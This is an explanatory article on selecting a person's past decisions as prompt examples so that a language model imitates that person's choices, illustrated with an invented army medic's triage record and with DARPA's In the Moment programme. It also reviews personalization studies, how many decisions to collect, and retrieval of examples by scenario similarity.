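# Choosing examples of a person's past decisions to make a language model decide as that person would

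## How the method works and where it came from

Putting some of a person's past decisions in a large language model's prompt can steer the model toward deciding as that person would. That person is the target person, and each past case shown in the prompt with its decision is an example (papers also say exemplar, demonstration or shot). The method suits questions on which competent people disagree, such as which of two wounded patients to treat first. More medical knowledge alone can't make a model do well on such a question, because the correct answer is what the target person would do.

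The method relies on in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). For example, a model given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word will usually produce French without being asked to translate. The adjustment lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. The main alternative is fine-tuning, in which engineers change the weights by training the model further on the person's decisions. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, point out that retraining can take a lot of time and money, and that prompting can work particularly well where data are scarce, as in medicine. Data on one person's decisions are even scarcer, and forty triage cases, though enough to fill a prompt, are very little text for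 training.

### Four steps and an invented medic

The method is to record the person's decisions, choose some of them for the new case, put those in the prompt, and let the model decide. The full set of recorded decisions is called the example pool.

The six decisions below are an invented example of what a researcher might collect from one army medic who had to choose, each time, which of two patients to treat first.

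| Decision | Setting | Treated first | Made to wait | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Convoy ambush | Soldier from the medic's own unit | Civilian | Equal |
| D2 | Convoy ambush | Passenger | Drunk driver who caused a crash | Equal |
| D3 | Field hospital | Own soldier | Prisoner | Equal |
| D4 | Convoy ambush | Patient with a chest wound | Patient with a leg wound | Unequal |
| D5 | Market bombing | Bystander | Bomber | Equal |
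| D6 | Convoy ambush | Patient with a blocked airway | Patient with a fracture | Unequal |

The new case is another convoy ambush. A soldier's negligence has injured both him and a comrade, and the negligent soldier is bleeding more heavily. The model must decide which of them this medic would treat first.

Suppose a program picks D2 and D6 from the pool. It first writes out the crash, the two patients and the medic's choice to treat the passenger. Then it writes out the case of the blocked airway and the fracture, again with the medic's choice. Finally it adds the new case, with its two patients but no choice. A language model continues text, and the continuation that fits the pattern is a choice between the negligent soldier and his comrade. The program reads that choice from the model's output. It may pick a different pair of past decisions for the next new case.

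The invented record does not settle the new case, because none of its decisions required the medic to weigh blame against urgency. In D2 and D5 the medic treated the blameless patient first, but the patients' wounds were equally serious. In D4 and D6 the medic treated the more dangerous wound first, but neither patient was to blame for anything. A prompt that shows only D2 and D5 suggests that the medic decides by blame, while one that shows only D4 and D6 suggests that the medic decides by urgency. Both prompts are truthful, but they may well push the model toward opposite answers, so choosing the examples is a problem in its own right.

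### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Triage became a test bed for this kind of work through In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2022) announced that the programme would last three and a half years, with 24 months on triage in small units, then 18 months on mass-casualty events. A possible third phase would develop the technology further with a partner. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were to find ways of measuring how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research were to build the algorithmic decision-makers, and CACI was to run the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses took on policy, law and ethics.

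Matt Turek, the programme manager, was interested in decisions that have no correct answer and on which trusted people disagree. Uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make these decisions harder. He expected them to require methods that do not rely mainly on training data, because methods that do tend to be brittle. Error rates are little help in judging whether to trust a system when no answer is correct, so Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, proposed a numerical score of how closely the system's attributes match those of the human who must decide whether to rely on it. Trust here means willingness to delegate. The programme's hypothesis is that a medic will more readily delegate decisions to a system that decides as the medic would.

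An attribute, in this vocabulary, is a named consideration that people weigh differently. The programme's evaluation team currently works with four, as McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define them:

- Merit focus: how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far someone ranks patients by their closeness to the decider's own military unit.
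- Personal safety: how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- Search or stay: how far someone prefers looking for further casualties to treating the ones at hand.

In the invented record, D2 and D5 are evidence of a high merit focus, and D1 and D3 are evidence of a high affiliation focus. D4 and D6 depend on medical urgency, which is not on the list.

A target profile is a set of attribute values toward which researchers steer a model. They can measure it from a real person or make it up. McVay and colleagues say the programme aims to "set AI to the way that a particular expert would decide", which sounds very close to the method described above, but they assess a person's attributes and steer the system toward the resulting values. They do not mention putting the person's own past decisions in the prompt. The difference matters because a profile discards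 the cases behind it. For example, the invented medic might hold drunkenness against a driver but forgive a comrade's carelessness. A well-chosen pair of past decisions might show that distinction, which a single number for merit focus cannot.

The choice of attributes is unsettled. DARPA (2025) wrote, "We need to understand what to align to," in notes for small businesses that wanted to bid for supporting research. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, reports that British trials with the programme's methods in October 2025 kept merit focus and affiliation focus and added a patient's potential quality of life and quantity of life. Dstl had not yet done the analysis when it published that account in March 2026. Examples have some appeal here because a past decision can convey a consideration that nobody has yet named.

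Phase 2 of the programme began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, so its planned eighteen-month term is ending now, around October 2026. DARPA does not appear to have announced an extension, a formal close or a third phase. Results were still coming out over the summer. MHSRS's *Breakout Sessions* (2026), the timetable of a military health research symposium, lists McVay's talk, which included tests with military medics, for 5 August. Sources differ on how far the work has moved beyond triage. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents Phase 2 as an extension to cybersecurity, whereas McVay and colleagues list cyber defence among possible future directions. The programme has also supported work on civilian choices, such as *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

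### From descriptions to examples

An early language-model system by Hu and colleagues at Kitware, BBN and Kairos Research relied on descriptions because the researchers had no set of triage decisions to draw on. Citing a "lack of alignment data", they mainly used zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples.

They first needed cases. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios, each with several possible choices, and labelled the choices as high or low on an attribute. There were six attributes:

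- Protocol focus (3 scenarios): sticking to the rules even when circumstances argue for an exception.
- Fairness (6): valuing no patient more because of group, identity or past conduct.
- Risk aversion (8): preferring the narrower range of outcomes, even at some cost in expected value.
- Continuing care (12): staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones.
- Moral desert (12): favouring patients with more moral merit.
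- Utilitarianism (21): maximising the benefit to the whole group.

Moral desert is close to what the programme now measures as merit focus, and a high affiliation focus looks much like low fairness. The definitions also overlap. Someone who treats the passenger before the drunk driver shows high moral desert, but also low fairness, because past conduct influenced the choice. The author of each scenario assigned the labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The link between choice and attribute was meant to be obvious. The targets in this study were constructed profiles, such as "high fairness" or "low risk aversion", and were not based on any medic's actual choices.

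For each target, the researchers wrote a paragraph that defined the attribute and described how a person high or low in it behaves. They put this paragraph in the system message, the standing instructions that precede the case. They also added a vote, running the model five times with the high description and five times with the low one. Choices from the runs that matched the target counted as positive, and choices from the opposite runs counted as negative. For example, if the target is high fairness, and four of the five high-fairness runs and one of the five low-fairness runs pick the civilian, the civilian scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the other patient scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the system treats the civilian. When the model favours the same option under both descriptions, the positive and negative votes cancel, which helps to remove the model's own leanings.

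Hu and colleagues measured success by alignment accuracy. Leaving aside repeated runs, it comes to

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q\in Q_a} m(q,a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes, $Q_a$ the set of scenarios that test attribute $a$, and $m(q,a)$ is 1 if the model's choice in scenario $q$ carries the target label and 0 if it does not. Because the average runs within each attribute first, one scenario on protocol focus weighs as much as seven on utilitarianism.

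With no description, Llama 2 13B matched high targets 49.4% of the time and low targets 50.6%. These two figures must add up to 100%, since an undirected model gives the same answers whichever target the researchers score it against. The description raised them to 79.6% and 76.1%, and the vote raised them further, to 83.0% and 86.4%. Mistral 7B also ended above 80% on both. Falcon 7B hardly responded, reaching only 46.5% and 48.9% with the description and vote together. All of these are small models from 2023, so the exact levels matter less than the finding that a described attribute can redirect a model's choices. The experiment could not test whether the same technique would capture a person, because it included no person to compare the models with.

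*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a later open-source tool from Kitware for running different decision-makers on the same cases and comparing their prompts and answers side by side. In one demonstration, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. Without a description of values to follow, Mistral 7B treats the thief first because of those injuries. With a prompt for high moral desert, it treats the other person first, citing "moral merit". This is almost the invented medic's new case, with blame on one side and urgency on the other. The description was enough to change the model's choice, but it doesn't show whether the medic would also treat the less injured person first, since a medic can care a good deal about blame when wounds are equal and still go to the heavier bleeding when they are not.

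On Hu and colleagues' triage scenarios, with constructed targets, descriptions raised Mistral 7B's score from 50.0% to 75.0% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48.6% to 74.1%, so in this comparison the larger model did no better with the same kind of description. Kaleido-XXL, a model that rates how relevant a value is to an option and whether it counts for or against, reached 82.6%. Ravichandran and colleagues also tried demographic groups as targets, using opinion-survey questions and descriptions by region, education or income. The gains were small, from 47.6% to 54.4% for Mistral 7B and from 58.6% to 58.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that predicting people's answers might require several demographic attributes together. A group label gives little information about any one member, and that person's own answers would be an obvious addition.

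Kitware says its system for Phase 1 of the programme used a few examples to help the model score each option on an attribute. A distance calculation then picked the option nearest to the target profile. ALIGN could not yet learn from examples when Ravichandran and colleagues described it in July 2025, but they listed decision-makers that do so among the "planned additions". Kitware has since described using few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) to adapt to individual decision styles. In the technical description, however, the target profile represents the person, and the examples serve to make the scoring more accurate, not to show the model what one medic did in D2 and D6.

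Few published studies test this exact method, in which a program retrieves one real person's triage decisions for each new case, and there appear to be none from 2026. The closest study from this year is *Echoes of Deeds* (September 2026), which tests how a history of moral choices in the prompt affects a model's next choice. Its benchmark, MoralLedger, covers 12 families of decisions that trade self-interest against a moral end, such as what to do about a €30 credit that a utility company has applied by mistake. Each decision offers three actions. A further test pairs the same histories with 200 decisions from an older collection, Moral Stories, to see whether any effect carries over to unfamiliar material. The prompts are very similar in form to the medic's, but the histories are constructed, so there is no real person whose next decision could be compared with the model's.

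## Collecting the person's decisions, and how many are needed

A decision is worth recording when other people might have decided the same case differently. Two of the invented medic's decisions hardly meet this standard. Nearly every medic would treat a chest wound before a leg wound (D4) and a blocked airway before a fracture (D6), and a language model would probably do the same without examples. D3 is more useful because some medics would refuse to rank their own soldier above a prisoner with equal wounds.

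Information theory puts a number on the difference. If a share $p$ of medics would choose the first patient, the target medic's answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A case that divides medics evenly carries 1 bit. A case on which 95% agree carries 0.29 bits, and one on which 99% agree carries 0.08. It therefore takes at least three or four decisions of the 95% kind to learn as much as from one case that divides medics evenly. An unexpected answer is the exception. A medic who goes to the leg wound first has either misread the case or revealed something unusual, and it is worth asking which.

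People can also split evenly over a case because it is vague and they are guessing. A guess might change a week later, so it reveals little about the person who made it. A good case is one that people disagree about but that each person would answer the same way again. Such cases are hard to write because the most informative ones are close to the medic's own tipping point, where the medic is also most likely to waver.

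The same problem arises in studies of patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested whether GPT-4 could predict answers in a discrete choice experiment, a survey whose questions each ask people to choose between treatments that differ in a few attributes. GPT-4 predicted more accurately when the differences were more salient. An earlier poster by the same group, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, suggests that questions also make more informative samples when their treatments differ more. But if the treatments differ so much that everybody picks the same one, the question is like D4.

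### Writing cases that isolate one attribute

Real emergencies mix several considerations at once, so researchers in the In the Moment programme wrote their own cases. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe a scenario as a series of events that a combat medic faces, with questions, called probes, placed along the way. Each probe targets one attribute. Ten probes, for example, target "volume of life", which is how strongly a medic prioritises the number of lives saved. In these, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. High scorers favour the patient who is more likely to survive, and low scorers favour the more critical one. Other probes target "quality of life", a preference for patients who should function well after treatment.

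Cohn and colleagues began with ten people, a mix of medical professionals and laypeople, who worked through three scenarios and gave 28 probe responses in total. Experts scored the responses for willingness to deny or withdraw care, concern for quality of life, and concern for the mission. The participants fell into clusters, which the team takes as early evidence that people have distinct and measurable styles of deciding. Because the group was small and included laypeople, the clusters may partly reflect medical training.

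Getting enough answers from each person proved difficult. Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile would need 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. The team used fewer and turned each person's scores into a smooth curve by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over every observed score and adds the bumps together. The curve shows how widely a person's choices vary as well as where they centre, but smoothing can't make up for too few answers. In the next study, 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics answered about 12 probes per attribute, which Cohn and colleagues concluded was too few for detailed curves. In that study, how closely a system's curve matched a participant's did not significantly predict the participant's trust in the system.

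The scenarios were part of the problem because they were often too unclear for participants to apply their own decision strategies with confidence. A medic who always favours the patient likelier to survive can show that preference only when it is clear which patient that is. The team had aimed for immersive scenarios, some in virtual reality, but now aimed for salient ones. They added TRISS scores, which estimate injury severity, here from the vital signs the medic could see, and cut each scenario to six probes. In the next study, the match between person and system did predict trust for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent.

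A person with steady values can also look inconsistent. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who cares most about the number of lives saved. This medic may start with the patients who have the best odds, then turn to the most critical ones once enough others are safe. If the record leaves out the earlier treatments, the two decisions will seem to contradict each other. The record should therefore include what had already happened when the person decided and which options they turned down.

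Cohn and colleagues use other people's answers to compensate for small records. A larger group, the calibration population, completes both simple trade-offs and realistic scenarios. The team uses their answers to estimate how likely someone with a given level of the attribute is to make each choice, then uses those likelihoods to infer a new person's profile from a few choices. When they rescored the last study this way, the match predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. They devised the method after seeing the original results, so it still needs a test on new participants.

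Cases that isolate one attribute are not enough for a prompt, because blame and urgency conflict in the new case but in none of the medic's six decisions. The record also needs some cases where they conflict, ideally to different degrees. For example, the negligent soldier's wounds could be slightly worse than his comrade's in one case and far worse in another.

### Drawing trade-offs out of patients

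Questions about treatment often involve such conflicts. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a language-model assistant, still in development, that uses structured scenarios to learn a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. The assistant tracks how these priorities change with context, then applies them to a new medical situation and suggests a treatment.

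P4 also shows the values behind each suggestion and points out where a person's answers conflict, so the person can correct the record. Suppose a patient accepts a ventilator in one scenario and refuses it in a nearly identical one. The patient may have made a mistake, or may care about a detail that differs between the scenarios, such as the chance of going home. Asking the patient why is probably the easiest way to find out, and it takes far less effort than collecting the extra cases a researcher would need to infer the reason.

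Participants and an early prototype of the system agreed 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine. Human surrogates, the relatives or friends who decide for a patient who can't, seem to do much worse. Howard and colleagues report in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics* that surrogates in studies with hypothetical scenarios correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a treatment 54% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

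The comparison is weaker than it looks because NUS Medicine does not report how many people took part, or whether they chose before or after seeing the system's suggestion. Someone who reads a reasoned suggestion first may agree partly because it is persuasive. The scenarios may also have been easier than those the surrogates faced. A fair test would give the surrogate and the system the same questions and hide the patient's answers from both. The baseline also matters. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* puts typical caregivers at only 50%, and any system looks better against that figure than against Howard's upper one.

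### How many decisions to collect

The number of decisions needed can mean either the size of the example pool, which depends on how long the person is willing to answer questions, or the number of examples in each prompt. A project might collect 60 decisions and show the model five of them for each new case.

A larger pool of past decisions is more likely to include some that are relevant to the new case. Showing the model more of them gives it more evidence, but also more irrelevant material. Sometimes only part of the pool is usable. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) imitates individual evaluators using their own past judgments. It first predicts whether an evaluator has a preference, and then which option the evaluator prefers. The second prediction can use only judgments in which the evaluator had a preference.

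A simple calculation shows how much the choice of cases affects the size of the pool. Let $x$ measure how much worse the negligent soldier's wounds are than his comrade's. At $x=0$ the wounds are equally bad, and at $x=1$ the negligent soldier will die without immediate help while his comrade has a scratch. The medic treats the comrade first if $x$ is below a threshold $t$, and the negligent soldier first if $x$ is above it. Assume the medic always follows this rule and $t$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each decision then shows whether $t$ is above or below the $x$ of that case.

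The quickest way to find $t$ is to halve the remaining range with each decision. The first case has $x=0.5$. If the medic treats the comrade, $t$ must be higher, so the next case has $x=0.75$. After five decisions, the interval containing $t$ is $1/2^5 = 1/32$ wide, or about 0.03.

Now suppose the five cases fall at random points. Together with $t$, that makes six random points between 0 and 1, which cut the scale into seven gaps. By symmetry, each gap has an expected width of $1/7$. The record leaves open the two gaps on either side of $t$, so the expected width of the open interval is $2/7$, or about 0.29. With $n$ random cases, the expected width is $2/(n+2)$.

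| How the researcher places the cases | Interval left after 5 decisions | Decisions needed for an interval of 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the remaining range | 1/32 (0.03) | 5 |
| Evenly spaced, fixed in advance | 1/6 (0.17) | 31 |
| At random | 2/7 (0.29), on average | 62, on average |

Sixty-two unselected decisions thus locate this medic's threshold about as well as five chosen ones. No method that uses yes-or-no answers can do better than halving, since $n$ answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ kinds of person. A fixed questionnaire falls between unselected decisions and halving, but everybody answers the same cases, which makes it easy to see which cases people disagree on.

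Even with the wide interval, the model can decide most new cases correctly. If new cases also fall anywhere on the scale with equal probability, and the model places the threshold in the middle of the remaining interval, its expected error rate is a quarter of the interval's width. That is under 1% after five halving decisions and about 7% after five random ones. A test on random cases can therefore produce a high score from a small record even though the model is still guessing on the close calls, which are the cases where people would want to know what this medic would do.

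Real people are less consistent than this medic, so a researcher needs to ask them more questions. If the medic gives the "wrong" answer one time in ten, the chance that all five halving answers are right is only $0.9^5$, or 59%. One slip sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later answers can't correct it. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 87%, but takes 15 questions. The 87% also assumes that slips are independent. A medic who remembers the last answer will repeat it, and slips are most likely near the threshold, where the halving method asks most of its questions. A researcher can reword the repeats and spread some questions around the estimated threshold so that one odd answer affects the estimate less.

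The number rises further when there are several attributes. Finding four separate thresholds takes 20 decisions instead of five, even if the person is perfectly consistent. If the medic's threshold for blame also depends on whether the negligent soldier belongs to the medic's own unit, blame alone has two thresholds. With three such yes-or-no conditions, it has up to eight, which would take up to 40 decisions to find. The estimate of 30 to 50 probes from Cohn and colleagues therefore looks reasonable.

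### What happened as the number of choices grew

Few experiments vary how many of one person's choices a model is given, and those that do often train the model on other people's choices first. Their results therefore can't be used to predict how well a method that only puts examples in a prompt will work. Most of these experiments are also about which of two written answers a user prefers, which is a matter of taste and has lower stakes than triage.

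In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a model on choices from many constructed users so that it learns to use a handful of choices in its prompt. A new user's choices go only into the prompt, with no further training. The researchers also test plain prompting, with the same kind of examples but no special training. They measure the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalised answer to a generic one, so 50% means no gain.

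Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a method called PReF that does not put the user's choices in a prompt at all. They train a set of base functions $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^J$, shared by all users, each of which scores an answer on something like formality or length. The score that user $i$ would give to answer $y$ to question $x$ is a weighted sum,

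$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^{j}\,\phi^{j}(x,y),$$

and the probability that the user prefers one answer to another rises with the difference between their scores. A new user's choices serve only to estimate the weights $\lambda_i^j$. These then guide what the language model writes, without any change to the model itself.

Two studies rely on prompting alone. Cheng varied how many sample questions GPT-4 received before predicting further treatment choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) put 20 of a respondent's own choices in the prompt, in a domain where the examples closely resembled the test questions. As a check, it also fitted a separate small neural network for each respondent to the same 20 choices.

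| Study | Whose choices | Training | Choices used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, general questions | Constructed users | Shared model; user's choices in prompt | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Win rate 65.7%, 69.3%, 72.1%, 82.6% |
| Singh and colleagues, reviews | Constructed users of familiar types | None | 4, 8 | Win rate 66.6%, 69.1% |
| Singh and colleagues, reviews | Constructed users of new types | None | 4, 8 | Win rate 61.9%, 59.1% |
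| Shenfeld and colleagues | Constructed users | Shared functions; weights for each user | 5, 10, 20 | Score 77%, 83%, 85% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | Shared functions; weights for each user | 15 | Win rate 67% |
| Cheng | Patients in a choice survey | None | 5, 10 | Accuracy 53%, 64%, then flat |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Survey respondents | None | 20 | Little or no gain |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Survey respondents | Small network for each respondent | 20 | Accuracy 82.4%; 76.1% with indecision allowed |

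The trained systems kept improving as they were given more choices. In Singh and colleagues' results, the largest improvement came from the last increase, from four choices to eight, so more than eight may help further. With plain prompting, the same increase led to a gain of 2.5 points for familiar types of user and a loss of 2.8 for new ones. The model, Llama 3.2 3B, is very small by current standards, and a stronger one might use the extra examples better.

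Part of the difference between the tasks fits the threshold calculation. The review writers varied in only two ways, positive or negative and concise or verbose, and four choices may well reveal most of that. Even the specially trained model gained only about two points here from four more choices. The users behind the general questions came from 1,500 constructed personas with many traits, and four more choices added over ten points on that task.

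The constructed users also gave unusually consistent answers. Singh and colleagues found that their first personas were too vague to answer consistently, so they had a model add details until the answers settled. The average entropy of a persona's answer fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (another unit of information). For a yes-or-no question, that is like going from a two-to-one split when asked repeatedly to a split of about 97 to 3. Real people's answers don't go through this process, so the curve in the table probably understates how many choices a model would need from a real person. Singh and colleagues also tested the trained model on 50 real people with 11 questions, and it won 68.2% of comparisons against the base model, but they did not vary the number of choices there.

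Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on real people by showing each volunteer 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the weights, and the last 15 tested them against GPT-4o's default answers. The 67% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%, so the benefit seems real but its size is uncertain. The test also relied on base functions that the researchers had trained entirely on constructed users. For constructed users, the score rose from 77% with five choices to 83% with ten, but only to 85% with twenty. The researchers call these scores win rates in one place and AUC, a measure of how well the system ranks preferred answers above rejected ones, in another.

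In PReF, choosing questions carefully also reduced the number needed. After each choice, the program picks the next pair of answers where it is least certain about the user's weights, much as halving puts the next case in the middle of the open interval. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. The advantage is smaller than the five against 62 in the calculation, as expected with several weights to estimate and noisy answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that more base functions describe users better but require more choices from each user. With 40 choices, they saw little benefit beyond six functions.

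Cheng's curve is the closest to plain prompting with examples of treatment decisions. GPT-4 scored 53% with five sample questions, which is close to chance if each question offers two treatments, and 64% with ten. This improvement does not prove that GPT-4 was learning about individuals, because if most patients in the survey wanted the same thing, it could have raised its score by learning what patients in general want. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026) concludes that language models can predict individual choices even when patients differ, but that performance can depend on how researchers write the prompt and structure the data.

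*Who Gets the Kidney?* reports the most troubling result for the method. The fitted network could predict a respondent's other choices fairly well from 20 examples, yet the language models made little or no use of the information in them. One possible reason is that when a respondent weighs several features of each patient, the weights are easy to estimate with arithmetic but hard to infer by reading 20 cases. The models may also favor certain patients so strongly that the examples have little effect. Whatever the reason, collecting more decisions of the same kind would not have been the obvious remedy.

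### Showing the whole record

If each triage case takes 150 words, 60 decisions come to 9,000 words, which current models can easily take in. A project could then skip selection and show the model every decision, so that it sees any that bear on the new case. But most of the record may be routine decisions like D4 and D6, and among dozens of these, the one pair that reveals the medic's view of blame may have little influence.

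Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, compare such a prompt with other methods. They use a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, short enough for one person to complete. Their users are all constructed, with preferences produced by GPT-4o. One dataset has ten characters from a fantasy role-playing game, each with a preferred action in 129 situations, and the other has eight types of user who differ in the explanations they like. The "many-shot" prompt contains all of a user's training data, which is half the total (about 64 situations for a game character and 50 questions for the other users). A variant asks the model to write a description of the user before it predicts.

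Thonet and colleagues' own method trains a model for each user. GPT-4o first reads the questionnaire, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the options differ, such as how humorous a reply is. A small language model scores every option on every feature. The method then finds the 20 weights that best explain the user's choices, and these weights are all it learns about the person at this stage. To generate text as well as predict choices, it then fine-tunes a language model using those scores. They report that this approach performed best overall. The models that read the long prompts were small and again included Llama 3.2 3B, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model would do with 64 decisions.

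Shenfeld and colleagues also conclude that in-context learning has difficulty with a large number of examples. Variational Preference Learning, a rival system in their comparison, scored 78% with five answers from a constructed user and 80% with both ten and twenty. However, that system first compresses the answers into a short list of numbers, which may be why it stopped improving. The result may therefore not apply to a model that reads all twenty cases in full.

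No published test from 2026 appears to compare giving a current model one real person's whole record of decisions with giving it a selection from that record. The experiment would be easy for anyone who already has the decisions. Until someone runs it, the full record belongs in every comparison as one of the options.

### Finding a stopping point

No published number of decisions can be safely applied to a different person or task, so each project has to find its own. The procedure below assumes a researcher has 60 decisions from one person.

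1. **Set aside the test cases first.** Pick 20 decisions at random from the kind of case the model will face, and keep them out of the pool. Cases from a halving procedure are unsuitable because they cluster around the person's threshold and are much harder than ordinary ones.

2. **Vary the number shown.** Keep the pool at 40 and run the model on the test cases with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, then with all 40. Repeat each run with the examples in different orders, and with different examples if the selection involves chance. Choose the smallest number after which accuracy stops rising.

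3. **Vary the pool.** Keep the number shown at that value and let the selection method draw from random subsets of 10, 20 and 30 decisions, then from all 40. If accuracy is still climbing at 40, more decisions will probably help. If it levelled off at 20, more decisions of the same kind probably won't, though cases on a neglected attribute might.

4. **Allow for chance.** With 20 test cases and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a difference of one or two cases means little. Rotating which 20 decisions serve as the test uses the record more fully, and averaging the curves of several people helps more. The model's own confidence is no substitute: in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* GPT-4's stated confidence rose from 75.6 with one sample task to about 79 with three, and stayed there with five, but a stated confidence is not a count of correct predictions.

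5. **Fit a simple model to the same decisions.** This borrows the check from *Who Gets the Kidney?*. If a small statistical model predicts the test cases well and the prompted model does not, the record is adequate and the prompt is at fault, so the time is better spent on the choice and presentation of examples. If both do badly, the record may lack the relevant cases, or the person may be answering inconsistently. Asking some questions again will help to tell which.

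6. **Confirm the choice on new decisions.** The settings that did best in these runs will look slightly better than they are, because luck helped to pick them. Ask the person for another 20 ordinary cases, and have the model predict each one before anyone adds it to the pool. If the accuracy holds up, collection can stop.

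## Choosing examples by similarity of scenario

The usual method is to show the model the past cases that read most like the new one. People tend to treat similar cases alike, so a medic's decision in one convoy ambush should be a fair guide to their decision in the next. The method also needs no labels, training or theory of what the person cares about.

### Ranking past cases by cosine

A program first turns each case into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a separate, smaller model produces from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the angle between two arrows measures how alike the texts are. For a new case $x$ and a past case $d$, with embeddings $\mathbf{e}_x$ and $\mathbf{e}_d$, scenario similarity is the cosine of that angle:

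$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_x,\mathbf{e}_d)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_x\cdot\mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_x\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the cosine. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and arrows at right angles have a cosine of 0.

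Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, describe the standard procedure, which for a person's decisions comes to this:

1. Embed every past case in the example pool and store the results. It is simplest to leave out the decision, since the new case doesn't have one yet.
2. Embed the new case.
3. Compute the cosine between the new case and each past case.
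4. Sort the past cases from the highest cosine to the lowest, and put the top $k$ in the prompt with their decisions.

For the invented medic's record and the case of the negligent soldier, the ranking might look like this (the cosines are invented too).

| Rank | Decision | Cosine | Setting | What the choice turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D4 | 0.91 | Convoy ambush | Urgency |
| 2 | D6 | 0.89 | Convoy ambush | Urgency |
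| 3 | D1 | 0.86 | Convoy ambush | Affiliation |
| 4 | D2 | 0.84 | Convoy ambush | Blame |
| 5 | D3 | 0.61 | Field hospital | Affiliation |
| 6 | D5 | 0.58 | Market bombing | Blame |

With $k=3$, the program picks D4, D6 and D1. None of them concerns blame. In two of the three the medic treated the worse wound first, which points the model toward the negligent soldier. D1 is about a soldier and a civilian, so it helps little in choosing between two soldiers.

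The medic might treat the negligent soldier first, but this prompt gives little evidence of that because the two routine decisions, D4 and D6, rank highest.

Similarity of scenario can mislead because the text of a case mostly describes details that did not affect the decision. A triage scenario may have ten sentences about the road, the smoke and the wounds, and half a sentence about who caused the crash. The embedding includes all of this, so the cosine similarity mainly reflects place and injury. D5 ranks last because it happened in a market, although it is one of only two decisions in which the medic had to consider blame.

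Showing four examples would barely bring in D2. D2 scores 0.02 below D1, and a change of wording or embedding model could easily reverse their order. In a pool of 60 decisions, a dozen routine ambush cases might rank above D2.

Choosing by similarity does work when the features that take up most of the text are also the ones that matter to the decision. If the new case were about whether to keep treating a patient under fire, decisions made during past ambushes would be much better evidence than any made in a field hospital, because the danger is part of the scene and affects the decision.

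### When the wording hides the structure

Researchers have documented the same failure in mathematics and logic, where it is easy to measure because the problems have correct answers. In *GraphIC* (2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem about a hiker on a 12-mile trail who walks four miles in the first hour and two in the second. The problem asks how fast she must walk the rest to average four miles per hour. Ranking examples by the similarity of their text retrieves a problem about another 12-mile hike, which asks for a time, and one about a relay race, which asks for a distance. With these examples in the prompt, the model wrongly concludes that the hiker has no distance left to walk.

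Their own method, GraphIC, retrieves a problem about stuffing envelopes and one about the price of toys. Neither is about walking, but in the envelope problem someone has a fixed number of hours, has already done part of the work, and needs to know the rate for the rest. With these examples, the model correctly finds that the hiker has six miles and one hour left, so she must walk at six miles per hour.

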